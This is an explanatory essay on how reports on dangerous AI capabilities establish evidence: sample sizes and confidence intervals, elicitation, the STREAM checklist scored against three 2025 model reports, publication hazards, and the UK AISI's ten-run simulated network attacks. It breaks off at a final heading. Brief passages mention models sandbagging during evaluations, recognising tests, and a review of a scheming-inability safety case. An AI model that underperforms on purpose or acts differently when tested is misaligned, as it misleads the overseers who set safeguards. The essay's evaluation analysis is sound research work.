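# Evidence, test coverage, sign-off and confidence in reports on dangerous AI capabilities

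## What a report on dangerous capabilities has to establish

In a model report, also called a system card or model card, a developer describes an AI model and gives the results of its safety tests, usually at the time of release. Several leading developers include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. These usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for biology and drug development, has a section on each.

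Independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also publish evaluations. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final findings on 13 November, four days before the public release.

Developers use this evidence to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Many have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In a November 2026 system card, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and "High" for biology and chemistry, one level lower. The blogger thezvi quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

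Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, because the model versions and often the questions are private, so they have to rely on the report. It needs to establish four things: what the testers sampled, how much of the range of threats, tasks, model versions and methods of use they covered, who is responsible for the conclusion, and how confident that person or body is in it.

### From a test score to a release

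Suppose a company publishes the conclusion that its model does not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The threat comes from an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed checklist for reporting such tests. A small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree is trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a large obstacle for such a group, so the company tests whether the model gives expert advice when an experiment goes wrong.

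The test has 200 multiple-choice questions. Evaluators call each question or task an item, and each attempt by the model, at one item or at the whole test, a run. The model gets 52% of the items right, while science undergraduates got 60%. The company had declared beforehand that any score below the undergraduates' would rule out the capability, meaning that it would accept the evidence as showing that the model is below the threshold.

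Chance alone can undermine this. If the 200 items are a random draw from the questions the company might have asked, the 95% confidence interval (a range computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) runs from about 45% to 59%, just under the line. With 50 items it would run from 38% to 66%, and the company could not rule out a true value above the line. Very small samples need exact intervals rather than this approximation. Results on questions written from the same template also tend to be correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, applies a standard correction for this. With 200 questions in families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the sample carries about as much information as 105 independent questions, and the interval widens to roughly 42% to 62%, which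 crosses the line.

A percentage alone doesn't show its sampling basis, so a report also needs to give the tasks, attempts, people and model versions behind the conclusion, and explain how the testers chose them. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI gives part of this information for a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to the passage that Turner (2026) reproduces in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is understandable given these small numbers.

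Even if the 52% is reliable, it records what the model did, and the company wants to know what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls these performance and competence. Evaluators try to close the gap through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out the most a model can do. If the invented company gave its model one plain prompt and no tools, its result is closer to what a user making little effort would get than to what a determined group could get.

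A model's test score can understate what it knows if it refuses some of the questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra share the same weights, the numbers set by training, and OpenAI added no training data or fine-tuning for Rosalind, the biology version. The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. That 15-point gap is hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge. OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Rosalind's result to 85.0%, above the company's indicative threshold of 80% for High capability on this test. The adjusted score surely overstates what Rosalind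 knows, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate a model's knowledge than to underestimate it.

Test conditions need the same care. OpenAI corrected another score in its GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had obtained the first figure with web search on, but the comparison models' figures with it off. The model version can also change during testing. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A refusal rate reported without naming the variant could be accurate for one and badly wrong for another.

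The report must next connect capability to risk. In biology, for example, a skill matters to the extent that it removes an obstacle for a particular person. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, asks evaluators to specify the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and what still stands in the way. The aim is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Writing a protocol is different from carrying it out, and the primer contrasts a study of each. In the first, novices with a frontier model wrote feasible laboratory protocols more often than novices with the internet alone. The second, a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on completing the work.

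The invented company tested neither. It used multiple-choice questions in place of laboratory work, and the results may mislead in both directions. A model that beat the undergraduates might still not help a novice complete an experiment, and one that scored below them might help in ways the questions don't test, such as watching a video of the experiment and pointing out the mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evaluators often use such substitutes because weapons treaties, security laws and the danger of publishing the results all limit direct study. They find it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

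Coverage is partly a matter of judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as the question of whether a test measures everything it claims to or only the part that is easy to measure. For example, a set of two hundred troubleshooting questions may cover troubleshooting well but still be a poor test of weapon-making as a whole.

The last step is the decision to release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, which is appealing because a tester can measure a skill more easily than the chance of an attack. But a threshold stated in words does not specify which score crosses it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on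 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and studies of uplift as work still to be done.

When the evidence cannot rule out a capability, a developer may make a precautionary classification, treating the model as above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues recount that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had reached the relevant level, but the company could not rule out that further testing would, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Such a classification is a decision about who bears the burden of the uncertainty and does not establish that the model is dangerous.

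Somebody has to make that decision. In the invented company, one team ran the questions, another judged how relevant they were to weapons, and executives chose the release date, so each can blame the others if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. Sign-off means that an identified person or body approves a conclusion and becomes answerable for it. An outside evaluator normally answers for its own tests and not for the release. Where publishing evidence would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestations, in which an outside party states that it has seen evidence left out of the public report. That party vouches for the evidence but does not thereby approve what the company did with it.

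### Finding nothing

The invented company might instead make the more modest claim that "we found no evidence of the capability". A company that had hardly looked could truthfully make the same cautious-sounding claim.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and testers then try to elicit it and fail. If their method would succeed nine times in ten on a model that has the capability, and never on one that lacks it, the reader should lower that probability to about 9%. If the method would succeed only one time in twenty on a model that has the capability, the probability falls only to about 49%. A report could describe both failures in the same words, even though the second is almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

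Kaur gives the general rule. Let q₁ be the rate at which a procedure brings out the harmful behaviour if the worrying hypothesis is true, and q₀ the rate if the reassuring one is true. After n independent attempts that all come up empty, the reader should multiply the odds on the worrying hypothesis by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the tests provide no evidence either way. The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, they count as one attempt. Repeating a weak method doesn't help either if it fails every time for the same reason, such as the model lacking a tool it needed.

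To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model that they know has the capability, so that they can measure how often their method finds it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate. Without that rate, a reader cannot weigh the null result.

Kaur shows that a test with no failures is still useful evidence. A model that produced harmful output on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, so a result of zero failures is strong evidence against a rate that high. For a model that fails once in a thousand prompts, the chance is 59.4%. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 520 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. That rate may be tolerable for rude answers but too high for instructions that need to work only once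 to cause harm.

The less effort testers put into eliciting a dangerous capability, through prompts, tools and computing time, the more likely they are to find nothing, and readers can't tell how hard they tried unless the report describes that effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of weak elicitation from cybersecurity, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. For AI agents, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that trivial changes to the set-up can reverse a reported result.

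The 2024 paper goes further and argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, since somebody may always find a better method later. This seems right as a point about proof, but release decisions rest on probabilities, and a method that reliably works on a capable reference model does shift them. A harder objection is that the new model may not behave like the reference. In experiments, models have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests checking for sandbagging by training the model further on the dangerous task, reasoning that a model could not easily hide a skill from such training. It also calls for independent reviewers to read the record of the elicitation, including transcripts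 of individual runs.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A company that says it is "95% confident" has usually computed a confidence interval, which accounts only for chance variation in the sample. More test items and more independent runs will narrow the interval.

Adding questions to a test does not resolve doubts about whether it measures the real threat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it claims to measure. A company could write ten thousand troubleshooting questions, reduce its margin of error to about one percentage point, and still learn nothing more about how novices would perform at a laboratory bench. Outside reviewers encountered this problem when they assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against their developers). *Lessons from External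 Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how they asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the behaviours tested. The main disputes were about whether the tests captured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, and the reviewers did not think precise arithmetic could settle them.

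The tester or the developer may still not have told the whole story. Developers know what went wrong in training and how unreleased versions scored, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, some of it for legitimate reasons. The invented company may have tested three versions and published only the lowest score, or tested only with the safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues cite testing only with safeguards on as a known form of selective reporting, because it makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. They cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning from another industry. An honest outside evaluator can also produce misleading results if the developer hands over a weaker version than the one it releases.

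Better statistics cannot remove this doubt, but access reduces it. An outsider can be given the pass mark before testing begins, and an auditor can be allowed to read the raw transcripts and test the version that customers will get. An assurance level, a stated grade of how far readers may rely on the auditor's conclusion, would also have to reflect how much of this access the auditor had.

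## A reporting checklist applied to three model reports

Most readers will never see the transcripts, so they have to judge a test by the details the developer puts in the model report. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It lists the details they think an outsider needs to assess a test of chemical or biological capabilities. Two months later, three of its eight authors used it to score reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found gaps in all three reports.

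### How the scoring works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and graded it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what the developer compared the model's performance with, and how the developer interpreted the results.

Each criterion has a "minimum" and some further details for "full credit". A report scores 0.5 if it gives everything in the minimum and 1 if it also gives all or most of those details. If it leaves out any part of the minimum, it scores 0, however many of the further details it gives. For example, a developer that reports running a test ten times but gives no confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty gets 0 on that criterion.

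No test is scored on all 28 criteria. Three apply only when people grade the answers and three only when a model does. Another three apply if there is a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who took the same test, and two apply if there isn't. So 23 criteria apply to a test with graded answers and a human baseline, and 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a baseline. Scorers assess each test separately, but they can apply the five criteria on interpretation once to the whole report.

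These eight criteria bear most directly on what the testers sampled and how sure the developer can be:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | How many the model attempted | If the original test was longer, its length and how the testers chose the subset |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure | The number of runs behind the figures |
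| Model version | Whether the tested version matches the released one, and which safeguards were on | If it doesn't match, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools and any supporting software | How the testers designed the prompts, the limits on time or text, the sampling settings and any fine-tuning data |
| Score ranges | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would do so, why, and when the developer chose them |
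| Falsification | Which results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered these in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |
| Time | Some statement of how long the relevant team had to interpret the results before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the company handled them |

Scorers count only what the model report contains. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores but the model report omits them, the developer gets no credit for them. This is strict, but it seems fair to measure a report by what its readers can find in it.

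The authors set an even stricter pass mark and consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They included the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

### Sampling and elicitation

Shortening a test can change what it measures. If the developer keeps only unusually hard questions, a low score is weak evidence of how the model would do on ordinary ones. But a short version that keeps only the questions closest to a real threat may be more useful than the original. Readers can't tell which happened from the number of questions, so a report gets full credit only if it explains the choice.

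The uncertainty criterion is looser, because evaluators can choose which measure to report. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good practice, a hypothetical model averages 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Calculating an interval from the spread between the runs would give about the same result. Such an interval shows how much the average might change if the testers ran the same questions again, but not how much it might change with different questions, which can be the larger source of uncertainty in a short test. A report could still earn full credit with this interval alone.

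McCaslin and colleagues want developers to test model versions both with and without safeguards. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, an earlier model, the version with safeguards scored higher, possibly because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's abilities. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards might therefore underestimate what the released model can do.

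Another of their invented examples shows how much elicitation can matter. A model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions reaches 52.6% with better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it work through a task. It reaches 63.7% when the testers also raise its limits on time and text and keep the best of five attempts. All three figures could be accurate, and a developer that wanted to look safe would publish the first. To address this, the detailed scoring rubric includes an item on whether the report gives the most concerning score obtained under any condition. A company that tested several set-ups and published only the lowest score would have to admit it, lie or lose credit on that item.

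### Deciding in advance what a score means

Suppose a model scores 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A developer that hadn't chosen a threshold beforehand could call that score reassuring, and could probably have called 65% reassuring too.

The criterion on score ranges is meant to prevent that. Its example uses the same 60% threshold as the invented company's test in the previous section, and the developer registers that threshold with an outside party before testing. A lower score would be strong evidence against the ability, but a score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence for it and would call for further tests. This is because multiple-choice questions are probably easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the harder task, but a model that passes may still fail at it. The developer also says its main doubt is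 that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most weapons projects wouldn't use.

A threshold for one test doesn't settle the overall rating when a developer has run ten tests and some point each way. The falsification criterion therefore concerns the conclusion as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of these happened:

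- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help
- testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts
- internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel thinks that safe release requires stricter safeguards

Without such a rule, a company can explain away each bad result separately. The company could depart from the rule if new information justified a different interpretation, but it would have to acknowledge the change.

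The rubric gives full credit to developers that state whether they registered their conditions in advance, even if the answer is no. A developer that chose its thresholds after seeing the test scores could therefore get full credit by admitting it. This makes sense for a disclosure standard, since readers would then know to discount the result, but someone who saw only the rubric score might take it as a sign of good scientific practice.

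The time criterion matters because a careful rule is of little use if people don't have time to apply it. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases the people responsible had only hours or days to consider the results. The standard's example gives the date testing ended separately from the period in which the team discussed the results. In a rushed release, that period might be much shorter.

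### What the three reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers weren't trying to comply with it.

For most tests, two analysts separately assessed every criterion and recorded the passages that supported their judgements. All three authors then met to settle differences, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst made the first assessment for Gemini, because of a lack of time. The authors sent the assessments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the assessments.

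They counted 23 criteria. They don't explain why the total isn't 28, but merging the alternative branches for grading and baselines gives 23. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by at least one. None of the three reports met the other seven.

The figure of 16 overstates how well any single report did, because it combines the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any of the reports. Anthropic's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

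All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but even for that test, a reader would have to combine their reports to get a full account. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two reported.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without human scores, readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took that test in a harder format. Still, a reader who learned that Gemini did about as well as experts or better would get quite a different impression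 of it than one who learned only that it beat earlier versions.

A missing question count or human score is easy to add, since the developer can copy it from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Some of the other criteria that no report met take more work. None of the reports gave an example question, described its elicitation in enough detail or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but neither told readers how such results would combine into a higher rating.

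The people who wrote the standard also assigned the scores, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgements. Consulting the companies reduces the risk of factual mistakes, but it doesn't test whether independent scorers would reach the same totals. The specific omissions are easier to trust than a small difference between two developers' scores, because anyone can check the omissions against the reports.

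The sample isn't representative either, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that had published enough to make a comparison worthwhile. A July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists no chemical or biological evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. The same survey credits Claude Opus 4 with a "high" level of detail and more than ten evaluations, although it met at most 11 of STREAM's 23 criteria. The survey compares companies with one another and gives weight to the number of tests, while STREAM checks each test against a fixed list. Anthropic could therefore easily have been among the most open developers of 2025 and still have told readers too little to check its results.

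### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory work. OpenAI said in the o3 report that it had used a single-answer multiple-choice format. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

SecureBio recommends a considerably harder format, in which the model must identify every correct option and no incorrect ones. With five options, a blind guess succeeds one time in five when only one answer is correct, but only about one time in thirty when any combination could be right. Partial knowledge also helps less, because a model can no longer succeed by recognising one obviously correct statement. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

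| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones. That is plausible, though a score of 59% doesn't look like a ceiling, and nobody would have suspected one from the o3 report alone. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

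SecureBio's recommendation appeared only after the o3 report, so it would be unfair to say OpenAI ignored it. In the same report, OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed another benchmark, on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Naming the format was enough for a specialist to see the problem later, but other readers needed a sentence on how that choice might affect the scores. More runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the tie.

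### Thirty-three private questions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 covers ten evaluations of biological risk, on subjects from virology to evading the screening of DNA orders. One of them, "Bioweapons knowledge questions", is a private set of 33 questions that Reed and colleagues attribute to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the card, the questions cover biological weapons and specific steps of the "weaponization pathway".

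Because Anthropic gave the number of items, a reader can work out roughly how precise the test is. If the questions are independent and come from a larger pool of similar ones, the approximate 95% margin of error for a score of *p* on *n* questions is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For a score near 50% on 33 questions, this gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. A model that got half the questions right could therefore have a true success rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The testers would need about 385 questions to reduce the margin to 5 points.

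Such a wide margin makes it hard to rule out a capability. If a developer had set a threshold of 60% on a test of this length, the model would have to get 14 or fewer questions right (42% or less) for the whole interval to fall below it. With 15 right, the interval would extend to about 62%. A model whose true rate was 50% would usually get more than 14 right, so the developer would often fail to rule out the capability even when the model was well below the threshold.

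Whether this calculation applies depends on how the authors chose the questions. If they tried to list every piece of knowledge that matters for a weapon, the 33 items aren't a sample from a larger pool, and the margin has little bearing on the result. The concern would then be whether the list is complete. If several questions deal with the same step, their results are probably correlated, which would make the 17-point margin too narrow.

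Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the card's description whether the model had to recall facts or plan and reason, or whether the answers were short summaries or fine technical detail. A single example question with the pathogen's name removed would clear up much of this and reveal far less of a private test than publishing the whole set.

Anthropic did not base Claude Opus 4's rating on any single test, and it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. The wide margin would have mattered more if the company had relied on these questions to argue that the model was safe.

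### Details too dangerous to publish

This openness could help people who want to cause harm. A thorough account of a weapons test may reveal which steps are hardest, which model gives the best advice about them, and how the testers got it to answer. Specialists call this an information hazard. A report can also do harm just by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, which they call an attention hazard.

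The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, made recommendations on this in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the contents of a report into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the limitations of the study.
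- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results and the techniques used to enhance the model.
- **Private:** specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets.

Some items can move between tiers depending on the test results. If a model has an exploitable weakness, for example, even the model's name may be too sensitive to publish.

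This overlaps with STREAM more than one might expect. The Forum also recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, but none of the three reports, published a few months later, did so. Danger alone doesn't explain the omission well, because the developers' own industry body had already suggested a safe way to publish examples.

STREAM and the Forum do conflict over elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only for a detailed description, while the Forum would keep most of that detail within trusted networks. Many of the Forum's experts wanted it published, but there wasn't enough agreement to put it in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent or their general approach. That would at least let readers tell a serious attempt from a casual one, although a hundred hours spent on a poor method could still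 miss the capability.

McCaslin and colleagues use attestation to let developers withhold detail out of caution without losing credit. A scorer treats the withheld detail as present if the developer confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement.

In principle, this removes most of the conflict, because a dangerous detail no longer has to be either public or entirely secret. How much it reassures readers depends on what the outside party says. A statement that it has seen the prompts shows only that they exist, while a statement that they also meet the standard of current best practice gives readers a judgement they can use. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues recommend the second kind, in which the third party verifies the quality of the work and says so publicly. They accepted attestations in their scoring,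 but elicitation was still among the criteria that no report met.

A useful attestation should also say what the outsider didn't check. SecureBio did this in its assessment of an OpenAI model that came after GPT-5.4. It said it hadn't systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain how well they would hold up against a highly motivated person. Without that statement, a reader might have taken SecureBio's involvement as a general endorsement of the safeguards.

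The case for secrecy also depends on what the developer is claiming. Some of the experts the Forum consulted argued for more transparency when a company says that its model *lacks* a capability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the results would be of little use to an attacker. If a model has crossed a threshold, there is more reason to publish only the overall risk level. This reasoning seems right for the results and the elicitation but less convincing for the test questions, which may contain dangerous information even if the model answers them badly.

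### What a perfect score would leave open

A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. For example, it could disclose that the developer asked 33 easy questions, ran them once with a poor prompt and chose the threshold afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that STREAM grades the reporting and shouldn't be used to measure whether a model is safe. Reports that follow STREAM can supply facts for judging the tests, but readers have to make that judgment separately. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4 supported its decision to activate stricter safeguards.

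Version 1 is also narrow. It covers benchmarks on chemistry and biology, but leaves out red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure uplift in people. Its authors think extending it to cybersecurity or AI research would be fairly straightforward. The omission of human trials may matter more as the benchmarks become too easy for models, because a developer could document its multiple-choice tests perfectly and say little about the study that decided the rating. Broader guidance is available but less specific. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. These requests apply to almost any evaluation, but they leave more room to argue about whether a report has complied.

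STREAM appears to have no second version and no published scores for 2026 model reports. The nearest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of external testers. The index uses its own grading scheme, so it can't show whether developers have filled the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Their impression in 2025 was that reports were becoming more detailed.

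None of the 28 criteria requires a developer to say who approved the conclusion. The closest is the criterion on disagreement, under which a developer explains how it handled any disputes, for instance by saying whether senior leaders heard about them before release. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three of eight safety staff object to a "medium" risk rating. A panel of three outside experts supports the rating by two votes to one, and the chief safety officer and chief executive then endorse it after two days of discussion. That report would identify who accepted the risk. But the criterion doesn't require developers to include this information, and a developer whose staff all agreed would have even less reason to do so.

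Staufer and colleagues proposed another format, "Audit Cards", in 2025 to record the circumstances of an evaluation, and it comes somewhat closer to addressing responsibility. McCaslin and colleagues describe the cards as covering the resources and data available to the evaluators, and independent review mechanisms such as peer review and audit trails. An audit trail can help establish afterwards who did what, but somebody still has to be answerable for the decision. Anthropic assigns that role to named officers in its policy, but a report could get full marks under STREAM without mentioning them.

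## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

A report can state its number of runs, as STREAM requires for full credit on uncertainty, and still leave readers unsure what conclusions that number supports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported giving the leading models ten attempts each at attacking a simulated company network. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can take over the network, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed, and ten failures are weak evidence that it can't.

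### The Last Ones

AISI built a network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out a whole attack, because its shorter hacking tests each cover a single skill. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

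AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. The three successful runs account for 96 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

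AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment), in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections.

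Both networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no active defenders and lack security tools that companies often use, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

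### What ten runs support

If every run has the same chance of success and the runs are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

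These intervals overlap so much that the newer version of Mythos Preview may be no better at this test. If both versions had the same success rate, a difference at least as large as 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

This does not show that the two versions were equally good. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each version. After seeing the results, that reader should put the probability that the newer version has the higher rate at about 90%. The two calculations measure different things, and the second is probably more useful to somebody deciding whether the newer version needs stricter safeguards. The testers would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

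The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also less certain than it looks. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and Opus 4.6 finished none, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21 for that difference. Mythos Preview's higher average number of steps is further evidence that it was better. AISI's chart of those averages shades the range between the best and worst run, which shows how much individual runs varied. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as testers add runs, this range tends to widen.

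Exact intervals matter here because the normal approximation, the usual formula behind the 17-point margin for Anthropic's 33 questions, can fail badly on small tests. Here are the 95% intervals that three methods give for ten runs:

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson interval | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
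| Exact interval | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |

The first cell is absurd, because ten failures can't show that a model will never succeed. The formula gives a margin of zero because it calculates the margin from the variation among the results, and ten identical results have no variation.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and the method did worse on smaller tests. Exact intervals are usually wider than necessary, and Fisher's test is similarly overcautious when comparing two models. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian calculation like the one above. For a safety test, the exact interval's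 extra width seems acceptable because the interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation but assumes a large number of questions. In his worked example, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. He suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the approximation for tests of that size.

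Despite this uncertainty, a single completed attack was enough for AISI to know that Mythos Preview had the capability under those conditions, unless a fault in the simulation had let it skip part of the work. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. With a true success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, and with a rate of 7%, about half the time. This assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker. That is true in The Last Ones, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

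### When every run fails

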